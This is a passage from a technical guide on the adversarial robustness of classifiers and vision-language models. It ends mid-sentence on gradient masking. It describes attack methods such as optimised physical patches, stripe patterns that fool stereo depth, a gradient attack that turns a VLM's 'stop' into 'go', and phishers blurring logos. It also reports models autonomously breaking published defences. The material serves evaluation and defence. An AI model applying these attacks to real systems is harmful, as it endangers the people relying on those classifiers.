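Classifiers rely on some features that people can see but give less weight. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) describes a test that puts the texture of elephant skin on a picture of a cat. People go by the outline and see a cat, while convolutional networks tend to go by the texture. Borji suggests this is because far more pixels lie inside an object than along its edge.

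Borji also lists failures on objects that are rotated, shifted, rescaled or in the wrong place, such as an elephant in a living room. These failures probably happen because most training photographs show things upright and where they belong. Most test photographs from the same source do too, so clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

A classifier can have high robust accuracy at 8/255 and still fail when an image is shifted or turned slightly. Moving a black-and-white digit sideways by one pixel changes the values along its edges by up to the full range, which is far outside any usual perturbation budget, but a person would hardly notice. These failures can occur without an attacker, although an attacker can look for them. Borji's essay is an opinion piece about the networks of its time, and newer models may do better, so the checks are worth repeating on the actual system.

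### Patches and physical patterns

An attacker in the street can't adjust every pixel that a camera records, but can put up a sticker and make it as conspicuous as they like. Borji's example is a sticker that makes a network label a banana as a toaster. The attacker optimises only the pixels of the patch $p$. To make it work outside the computer, the attacker averages over random placements, angles and lighting, written $T$:

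$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_T\left[\log P(\text{toaster} \mid T(x, p))\right]$$

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a demonstration from early 2026, made patches without this averaging and found that they needed pixel-perfect placement, which makes them unlikely to work as real stickers. A patch's success in an image file is therefore poor evidence that it will work physically.

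Simple patterns can be enough when they exploit the way a sensor works. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports such a case in systems that estimate distance and do no classifying. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and software measures how far each point shifts between the two images. Nearer points shift more. With a focal length of $F$ pixels, lenses $B$ metres apart and a shift of $d$ pixels, the distance is

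$$Z = \frac{F B}{d}$$

With $F$ = 1,000 and $B$ = 0.12, a surface 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 6 pixels, the software finds equally good matches at shifts of 6, 12 and 18 pixels, which correspond to 20, 10 and 6.7 metres. The software can therefore match the wrong stripe and misjudge the surface's distance.

The Florida team, led by Sara Rampazzi, found this weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. Ordinary fences can have a similar effect, so this is a safety problem even without an attacker. The team's defences change the matching step instead of adding striped examples to the training data. The university describes demonstrations but gives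 no error rates, so we don't know how often the failure happens.

Repetition alone doesn't always work. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that with a plain repeated pattern inside a small patch, the estimated distance was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The Florida team did get results from small patterns, but they placed them carefully.

A second camera also gives less protection than one might expect. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes scratching one lens of a commercial stereo camera. The system then reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away, when the real surface was 21 metres away. The software needs both images to compute a distance, so the clean lens can't correct the error caused by the scratched one.

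### Confident labels on meaningless images

Most classifiers have no way to answer "none of these". They turn scores into probabilities with the formula

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

A classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, a difference of 5 gives 99.3% confidence whether the picture shows an animal or static. Training pushes the scores apart on real examples but doesn't constrain them on other inputs. An attacker can therefore start from noise and adjust the image to raise one score until the network confidently names a familiar object. Borji shows patterns of this kind that are meaningless to people.

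Classifiers can fail unexpectedly even on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network confidently assigned some points more than 2 units from the centre, well outside both spheres, to the inner sphere.

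A test within a perturbation budget can't find nonsense images that a classifier labels with high confidence, because it always starts from a real image. Such images also get past a common safeguard, which is to send only low-confidence inputs to a human reviewer.

### When the answer should change and doesn't

A classifier can also be too stable, giving the same answer when a small change alters the true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes in handwritten digits, where classifiers had reached high robust accuracy at large perturbation budgets. Their program took a digit, found the training image of another class that came closest after small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it within the budget. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then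 labelled the results.

One of the tested classifiers had a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes its answer. The proof covered 87% of test digits at a maximum-norm budget of 0.4. On 100 digits altered by the program, the classifier kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the classifier would keep its original label, even when people saw a different digit after the change.

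Robust models did worse than an undefended one. On the digits that the program changed into another class at a budget of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. The program succeeded on only about a fifth of its 100 attempts, so the percentages are rough, but the undefended network also did better at 0.4.

This failure occurs when the perturbation budget is larger than the distance to a real change of class. If people see a different digit after a change of size $\varepsilon^*$, a model that is stable up to some larger $\varepsilon$ gives both images the same label and must be wrong about at least one. Ordinary test digits don't expose this because they are neat and well separated. Even a crude cue, such as the number of bright pixels, helps to identify an 8 among them and is very hard to disturb. Tramèr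 and colleagues found that training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but models trained for large budgets still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

At any attack budget, an assessor should ask both how often a classifier's answer changes when it shouldn't and how often it stays the same when it should change. Robust accuracy and robustness certificates measure only the first.

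### The same failures in vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes, but they are still vulnerable to pixel attacks. NVIDIA gave PaliGemma 2, a small open model, a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. With full access to the weights, NVIDIA used projected gradient descent to raise the score for "go" above the score for "stop" within eight steps. The model's free choice of words also gives an attacker more options. The same method could make it answer "eject", which the designers of a driving system would probably never have planned for.

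There is less evidence on physical attacks. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) still described it as unclear how well such driving systems resist physical patches.

These models often fail to notice a real change, even with no attacker. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one showing the wrong number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, to choose the correct count from four options. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores are based on majority votes of 25 viewers, so they slightly overstate individual accuracy.

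On altered pictures, 77% of the models' mistakes gave the normal count, so poor counting can't be the main cause. Models did worst when parts were missing, giving the normal count about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. This is a particular problem for inspection systems, which often have to check whether something is missing.

Warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised accuracy on those pictures by only 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also added 4.3, which suggests that recognising the animal triggers the stock answer. Larger models did better in most families, but Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures (96.9%) and only 47.5% on altered ones. Neither it nor GPT-5.6 Luna is its maker's newest model, so the size of the gap may have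 changed. Another test also found a large gap. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked five earlier models yes-or-no questions, such as whether an animal has four legs, and they scored 100% on original pictures and 25% on altered ones.

These studies don't test texture, unusual poses or meaningless images, so an owner can't assume that newer models have outgrown those failures.

### Competing explanations

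Researchers still disagree about why classifiers are so easy to attack. The oldest explanation that still has support is local linearity, the idea that a network behaves almost like a linear model near any given input, and many small changes add up. If this is right, a single step along the gradient should work nearly as well as a careful search. This was only partly true for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, because twenty small steps fooled it noticeably more often than one large step.

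*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account of adversarial examples directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the account implies that an input and its adversarial example should lie on the same piece. They didn't, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity, but approximate linearity could still hold because neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable, so having many inputs can't be enough to make one vulnerable.

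The fragile-features account correctly predicts that adversarial images transfer between classifiers and that a classifier can learn from mislabelled ones. The adversarial bugs are evidence that the account is not a complete explanation, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves allowed for other causes.

Gilmer and colleagues proposed that geometry makes vulnerability unavoidable once a classifier makes any errors at all. Their network for the two spheres made no mistakes on 20 million random points. An attack confined to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, although the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They proved that on this sphere, whatever the model, an error rate $\mu$ limits the average distance to the nearest error to roughly

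$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $n$ = 500, an error rate of 1% allows a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million allows only 0.21. On this account the only way to gain much robustness is to make far fewer ordinary errors.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain attacks on real images. Adversarial training makes networks much more robust even though it lowers their accuracy on clean images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues showed that a set of errors covering 1% of the images could lie at an average distance of 6.59 from them. The errors of an actual network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away. Geometry would have allowed about five times that distance, so something else caused the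 errors to be so close.

Another possibility is that robust classifiers exist but take too much data to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that even in a simple setting, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method. More data should therefore help, and it did, slowly, in the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues. But a shortage of data can't fully explain the lack of robustness, because changing the aim of training makes a large difference on the same dataset. In the tests by Crawford and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 0.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 and adversarial training gave 61.6%.

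The limit could also be computation, if the data is sufficient but finding the robust solution takes too much work. The two spheres offer some support for a weaker claim, that standard training struggles to find a robust solution even when the data is sufficient. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructed a nearly perfect robust classifier for them from a modest amount of data, while standard networks are extremely hard to train to the same result. This doesn't prove that every training method would struggle.

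A newer account looks inside the network. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features have to overlap. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

On ordinary inputs, few features are active and the sum of their overlaps stays small. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features at once so that their overlaps add up. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that more superposition made toy networks more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could show only that adversarial training reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in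 Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack from the overlaps in small synthetic networks, and attacks found by gradient descent matched it closely. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

These explanations are mostly compatible because they cover different parts of the problem. Fragile features are about what the data contains, superposition is about how a network stores it, linearity is about how small changes add up, and limits of data or computation are about why training doesn't find something better. The explanations conflict when someone presents one of them as the main cause, and the evidence doesn't settle whether any one of them is. The distinction matters to assessors because attacks that exploit patterns in the data should transfer to other models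 trained on similar data, while attacks that exploit one network's quirks should not. Assessors can't yet use any of these explanations to predict the failure rate of a particular deployed classifier.

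## Estimating how likely an attack is

People may not attack a classifier even if it is easy to fool. Whether they do depends on what they would gain, what an attack would require, and what else they could do with the same effort. To estimate how likely an attack is, the classifier's owner can describe the likely attackers, compare that description with what real attackers do, and then count attempts on the system itself. The estimate will be a range, usually a wide one.

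### Writing an attacker profile

An attacker profile adds economics to a threat model. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers the technical part. It divides attackers' goals into availability (stopping other people from using the system), integrity (making it give wrong answers) and privacy (extracting the model or its training data). It also lists six capabilities. Four involve influence over how a model is built, through its training data, labels, parameters or source code. Someone attacking a finished model mostly relies on the other two, controlling the inputs and sending queries to see the answers.

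The taxonomy calls attackers "gray-box" if they know only part of how a model works. For example, a criminal might know which payment details a fraud filter uses but not how it weighs them. Vassilev and colleagues point to finance, healthcare and cybersecurity as fields where such partial knowledge matters.

The taxonomy's categories don't include money. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that threat models should include costs, because attackers and defenders both make decisions on economic grounds. Adding costs gives a profile with seven entries. In the invented example here, criminals use stolen card numbers at an online shop, where a classifier approves or declines each payment.

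| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity: get a fraudulent payment approved |
| Gain | Goods that resell for about $100 per approved payment |
| Access | Can choose the amount, time, delivery address and device, but can't change the card's history |
| Knowledge | Gray-box: knows roughly what fraud filters look at |
| Number of queries | A few per stolen card, because banks block cards after repeated declines |
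| Cost of being caught | A lost card and a blocked account, with a small chance of prosecution |
| Cheaper alternatives | A shop with a weaker filter, or tricking the cardholder into approving the payment |

An attack is worth making only if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost, so a single entry can rule out an attack that the others allow. For example, a black-box attack that takes 300 queries costs almost nothing against a free online service, but against this shop it could use up a hundred stolen cards to gain $100.

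When estimating how likely an attack is, it is easy to overlook alternatives that take the attacker less effort. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked in 2022 why he should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection. Berlin added that computing an adversarial example is easy, and that the hard part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no pattern for defenders to recognise.

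Each profile describes one kind of attacker, so the shop needs several. An employee who could copy the filter's weights would have white-box access and would face very different consequences if caught. Profiles help the owner rank attackers and rule some out, but the owner needs counts of attacks to estimate a rate.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known companies. They considered the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and sent 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these before finding 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The rest were mostly pages unlike anything in the training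 data, such as pages with a company's new logo.

The evasions were crude. The phishers had restyled the company's name in 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo in 23, cropped the logo in 20 and left out the name in 16. None of these changes requires computing gradients, although Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that some phishers used gradients, since they can't tell from a finished page how the phisher made it.

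If the unread half of the pile was like the half they read, the whole pile held roughly 200 evasions, or at most about one per thousand pages analysed. This count leaves out evasions that failed completely, as well as those that worked so well that the detector confidently passed the page, because those pages never reached an analyst. It is therefore a lower limit on attempts, and is little help in estimating how often they succeed.

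An attacker may also face other defences besides the classifier. The same researchers describe how Facebook fights spam in four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines content with the kind of model that academics usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked them, and the first layer stops the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. The platform therefore faces many more attacks than ever reach the content classifier, and an owner should decide which of the two numbers to estimate.

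Query counts can be a misleading measure of how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors while looking the same to a visitor. Four teams succeeded on every page and detector, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were two specialists who finished on the last day. The team with 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12, and the 9,982 queries probably came from a script that took little human effort. The winners had planned an attack that needed many queries, but changed their minds when they saw how few the leader was using. The contest was also easier than a real attack, because contestants could see the exact probability that each detector gave to "phishing".

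### What incident records and surveys can count

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI systems going wrong, held more than 1,600 reports when Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A database like this can show that a type of attack happens but not how often, because nobody records how many systems were running or how many attacks went unreported, and a keyword search misses reports that use other words. Still, these are far fewer reports than a 2020 forecast by the consultancy Gartner would suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues quote its prediction that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples.

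Newer reports of AI-assisted attacks don't show how often people try to fool classifiers. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen hacking groups and criminals increasingly adopt generative AI, including systems of several cooperating AI agents. These attacks target computer systems in general, though they are a sign that skilled attacks are getting easier to carry out.

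Surveys can reveal incidents that were never published. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who work with machine learning about attacks on their systems. Some reported evasion or poisoning, so both happen outside laboratories. The researchers found no organisational characteristic that predicted exposure to threats. There may be none, but reported incidents were few, and a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. Respondents who already knew about machine-learning security perceived threats differently, so the answers partly reflect who was asked.

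Their next survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), measured opportunity instead, by asking 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and do. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion, where an outsider has the model and can also submit inputs. The share rose to 34.6% when it included every system where outsiders can submit inputs, whether or not they have the model. Practitioners also reported how many queries an outsider could make, and the paper compared their answers with how many queries 11 published black-box attacks needed.

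| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to assume attackers can make too many queries, since most attacks need a number of queries in a range where few systems set their limit. That's true, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, and those make up about 24% of the sample. A limit below 100 queries would block most of the published attacks.

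These percentages describe systems that somebody could attack, so 34.6% is not a probability of attack. They have a margin of error of about six points and depend on what the participants knew about their own systems. Attackers may have routes that the staff don't know about.

### The modified Drake equation

Two groups have tried to turn considerations like these into a formula. Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021), in *A Modified Drake Equation for Assessing Adversarial Risk to Machine Learning Models*, borrowed theirs from astronomy. The original Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a chain of uncertain factors. Theirs estimates $N$, the number of successful attacks on a model:

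$$N = R \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

They scored six well-known models and one of their own. The table shows how they set each input for GPT-3 (an early large language model) and VGG19 (an older image classifier).

| Input | What it stands for | How they scored it | GPT-3 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | Size of the organisation | Number of authors | 31 | 2 |
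| $f_p$ | How public the model is | 0 if unpublished, 0.5 if published, 1 if also open source | 0.5 | 1 |
| $n_e$ | Size of the model | 0 to 1, by number of parameters | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_l$ | "Learning ratio" | 0 to 1, by performance against the best model of its kind | 1 | 1 |
| $f_i$ | Quality control | 0 to 1, by whether the training data is large and diverse | 0.75 | 1 |
| $f_c$ | Share of queries that get an answer | 0 to 1, estimated | 0.5 | 1 |
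| $L$ | Time available to attackers | Years in public | 1 | 6 |
| $N$ | Successful attacks | Product of the above | 5.8 | 7.2 |

The result has no usable unit, since measuring $L$ in months instead of years would multiply every $N$ by twelve. A research paper's author list is also a poor stand-in for how attractive a company is to criminals. Better training data raises the estimate, which seems backwards for a factor meant to represent quality control. The equation gives an unpublished model an estimate of zero, but phishers regularly evade closed commercial detectors. It also has no term for what an attacker would gain.

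Kalin and colleagues say they meant the formula more as a way to think through the factors than as a new risk model. They never compared $N$ with a count of real attacks. They did calculate how strongly each input correlates with $N$ across the seven models, but $N$ is the product of those inputs, so the correlations only describe the numbers they chose. An owner can use the list of factors as a reminder of what to ask, but should ignore $N$.

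### FRAME

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe a more developed method that ranks the attacks a particular system faces. The owner first picks one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire with three parts:

- what the system does, what data it handles and what type of model it uses
- how easily the chosen attacker could do various things, such as change an input or see the model's scores, each rated from 0 to 1
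- how much harm various failures would do, also rated from 0 to 1

For each attack in a prepared list, the software multiplies the ratings of the conditions the attack needs to get its feasibility. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks. It then puts the feasibilities on a logarithmic scale and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

The success rate comes from published research. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract attack records from academic papers, including the kind of system attacked, what the attacker knew and how often the attack worked. If some records match the owner's system exactly, the software averages those and ignores the rest. If none do, it loosens the criteria step by step and gives less weight to looser matches. With $B_i$ as the average success rate of the records found at step $i$ and $w_i$ as its weight, the estimate is

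$$SR = \frac{\sum_i w_i B_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In an invented example, the closest available records average 40%, a looser set 70% and the loosest 90%. Weighting them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives an estimate of 54%, well above the 40% for the most similar systems.

Feasibility times success rate gives a likelihood $L$ for each mode. The software combines the two modes as if they were independent and multiplies by the impact $I$:

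$$S = 10 \times I \times \left[1 - (1 - L_{\text{digital}})(1 - L_{\text{physical}})\right]$$

The published formula for $I$ appears to have a misprint. It is the product of one minus each severity, so the impact shrinks as the harm gets worse, but according to the text it should grow. Subtracting the product from 1 would fix this.

One test system was a model that ranks customer reviews for an online marketplace. The chosen attacker could pose as a buyer and post reviews. Repeatedly rewording a review and watching where it appeared scored highest, at 5.98. Building a surrogate model from public reviews was second, at 5.59, and attacks that slow the system down or copy the model all scored below 3.

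The scores aren't probabilities. The method assumes that the chosen attacker exists and wants to attack, so it doesn't estimate whether anyone will try. The stretching step also makes feasibility relative, because the most feasible attack on the list gets a 1 even when the system is well protected. The scores can therefore be used to rank attacks on one system, but not to show that one system is safer than another.

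FRAME also tends to exaggerate the benefit of a defence. To allow for adversarial training, it multiplies the old score, which already includes a success rate, by the attack's success rate against defended models. If attacks succeed 80% of the time without the defence and 30% with it, the score should fall to 37.5% of its old value, but FRAME cuts it to 30%.

The evidence for FRAME's rankings so far consists of opinions. For six real systems, developers said whether they agreed with the five highest-ranked attacks, and three specialists jointly rated the accuracy of the rankings at 9 out of 10 on average. The specialists saw FRAME's output before they rated it, which tends to produce agreement, and nobody compared the rankings with attacks that had happened. A check of 50 extracted records gave an average accuracy of 0.8, so errors in the data are common. The specialists also asked to add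 a question about query volume, since monitoring might expose an attack that needs many queries. The survey of query limits suggests that query volume matters a great deal.

### Why past frequency is a weak guide

An owner with good logs can project last year's attacks forward instead of using formulas, but the logged count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. A successful evasion looks like a normal decision by design. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners in 2023 to rate their chance of noticing an attack from 1 to 100, the answers centred on 50, with half of them between about 25 and 75. The researchers judged the answers too uninformative to analyse. A count of known attacks is hard to correct for missed ones if the people who collected it can't say what share they would have caught.

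Published attacks are a poor guide to how likely real attacks are, because researchers pick problems that are interesting and convenient. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found that 63% tested image data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have obvious motives. Only 20% experimented on real systems. Any method that takes its success rates from such papers, as FRAME does, has the same selection bias.

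Attackers also choose their targets after seeing the defences. Suppose a shop suffers 50 attacks a month, installs a filter and then sees only five. The lower count doesn't measure how much criminals want to rob the shop, and if the owner removes the filter because attacks have become rare, the other 45 will probably return. The count can also jump with no change at the shop, for instance when a competitor improves its filter and criminals switch to this shop instead.

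Finally, attacks get easier over time. Past attacks may have been rare only because they needed a specialist, and language models are now taking over some of the specialist's work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of it they could do. The models received the code of a published defence against adversarial examples and 1,000 images to alter within a set limit, and worked without human help. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its accuracy on the originals. The test has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises.

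In the first results, from March 2025, the best model broke 21% of the real-world defences. The conference version four months later, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has the latest published scores:

| | Real-world defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of models | 37% | 87% |

Each attempt to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Sonnet 3.5 cost $0.51 per attempt and broke 13% of real-world defences, so each success cost about $4, far less than a human expert would charge.

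The 37% isn't the chance that an AI will break a given company's classifier. The models had the full code, which few outsiders have. Some of the defences had also been broken in published papers that the models may have seen in training, although giving a model the relevant paper didn't help it much. But the models sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to security. In the March results, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library.

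The scores are also well over a year old, and AI has since become much better at breaking into software. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that by February 2026 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of about eight. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. Epoch AI, a research group, describes Mythos Preview as a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code. Neither result concerns classifiers, but the skills overlap, so current models would probably break far more than 37% of these defences.

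In an attacker profile, this reduces the engineering effort that Berlin called the expensive part. It doesn't change the attacker's gain or the consequences of being caught. It also doesn't make crude alternatives less effective, so phishers who get through by blurring a logo still don't need anything better.

### A range for a fraud filter

Suppose the online shop from the attacker profile uses its filter to screen 1,000,000 payments a month. Before looking at any data, the owner guesses that between 100 and 1,000 of them (0.01% to 0.1%) are attacks, meaning fraudulent payments that somebody shaped to get past the filter.

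To update the guess, the owner has to express it as a probability distribution. A gamma distribution is convenient for an unknown rate, because updating it takes only addition. One with shape $a = 2.5$ and rate $b = 1/180$ has a mean of $a/b = 450$ attacks and puts 90% of its probability between about 100 and 1,000.

Reviewers then examine 20,000 of the month's payments in detail, chosen at random from those the filter approved and those it declined. They find $k = 6$ attacks. Scaling up gives 300 attacks a month, but only if the reviewers recognised every attack they saw. If they recognise a share $d$ of attacks and review a share $s = 0.02$ of payments, the update is

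$$\text{Gamma}(a,\; b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Gamma}(a + k,\; b + s d)$$

The table gives the new 90% range for the number of attacks in a month, and the range the owner would have reached if the reviewers had found nothing.

| Share of attacks that reviewers recognise | Range after finding 6 | Range after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 170 to 540 | 20 to 220 |
| 80% | 200 to 640 | 30 to 260 |
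| 50% | 280 to 890 | 40 to 360 |
| 30% | 380 to 1,190 | 50 to 480 |

If the owner knows only that reviewers recognise somewhere between 30% and 80% of attacks, the estimated range is 200 to 1,190. A month's work has moved the range upwards without narrowing it. Reviewing more payments would barely narrow it either. With five times as many reviews and 30 attacks found, the range would still be about 280 to 1,190, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about what share of attacks the reviewers recognise.

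Measuring what share of attacks the reviewers catch would help more. The owner can estimate this by slipping known test attacks into the review queue. The estimate will probably be too high, because the test attacks are ones that someone at the organization was able to think of.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If reviewers wrongly call one honest payment in 10,000 an attack, about two of the six payments they flag are honest. The sample must also include payments that the filter confidently approved, because reviewing only the uncertain cases would repeat the blind spot in the phishing study and miss the attacks that worked best.

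The calculation assumes that attacks arrive independently, but fraudulent payments often don't. One gang might send 400 payments in a weekend and then disappear for months, so the true range for next month is wider than the table shows. The estimate also goes out of date whenever the shop changes its filter, because criminals will then reconsider which shop to target.

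## Testing a classifier by attacking it

An estimate of how often people will attack a classifier does not include how often they will succeed. The owner can measure their success rate directly by attacking the classifier before anyone else does.

A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust there, because a better attack might have worked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can work.

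This limits what a robust accuracy score can mean. For a test image $x$, let $d^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier answer wrongly, and let $d(x)$ be the smallest such change that an attack has found. No attack can beat the true minimum, so $d(x) \ge d^*(x)$, and for any budget $\varepsilon$

$$\underbrace{\text{share of images with } d(x) > \varepsilon}_{\text{measured robust accuracy}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\text{share of images with } d^*(x) > \varepsilon}_{\text{true robust accuracy}}$$

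More searching can only lower the left side, so the score is an upper limit. (The exception, described earlier, is attacked images that no longer fit their original label, which push the score down unfairly.)

Models are hard to compare when we only have upper limits on their robustness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, suggest saving effort by dropping a new model if it scores lower on a quick test than the current model does on the full test, because further attacks can only lower its score. The dropped model would indeed score lower on the full test, but it may not be the weaker model, since the current one may have a flaw that the full test also misses.

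### The threat model and AutoAttack

The tester should fix the threat model before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to report whichever budget looks best. Defenders usually test against a white-box attacker who accepts any wrong answer. A classifier that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones with the same budget. The attacker should know the whole defence, including any input cleaning, but not the random numbers that the defence will draw.

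The standard first test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It has no settings to tune, so nobody can weaken it by tuning it badly. It runs four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is projected gradient descent with the usual loss and a step size that adjusts itself. The first step is twice the budget. At set checkpoints the attack halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far.
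- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss, aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, where the first two look for the highest loss within the budget.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

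An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein combined them because each one fails badly on some models. Across 49 published models, targeted APGD-DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, but Square Attack was up to 70 points behind, FAB 59 and APGD-CE 89. The attacks also succeed on different images. The best single attack on a defence called bilateral adversarial training left 31.19% accuracy, and all four together left 29.35%. The defence's paper had reported 58.6%.

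AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. On average, AutoAttack used about as much computation as the original tests, so the original scores were probably too high mainly because of the choice of attack, not a lack of computation. In the one exception, the original paper's score was 0.03 points lower, after an attack that used 180 random starts and much more computation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

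### Gradient masking

Many of the inflated scores came from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

The three-input classifier from the first section shows how easily this happens. Class A scored 0.1, class B always scored zero, and three steps of PGD flipped the answer. Now multiply all the scores by 1,000. The classifier gives the same answer as before on every input, so it is exactly as vulnerable. But the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor

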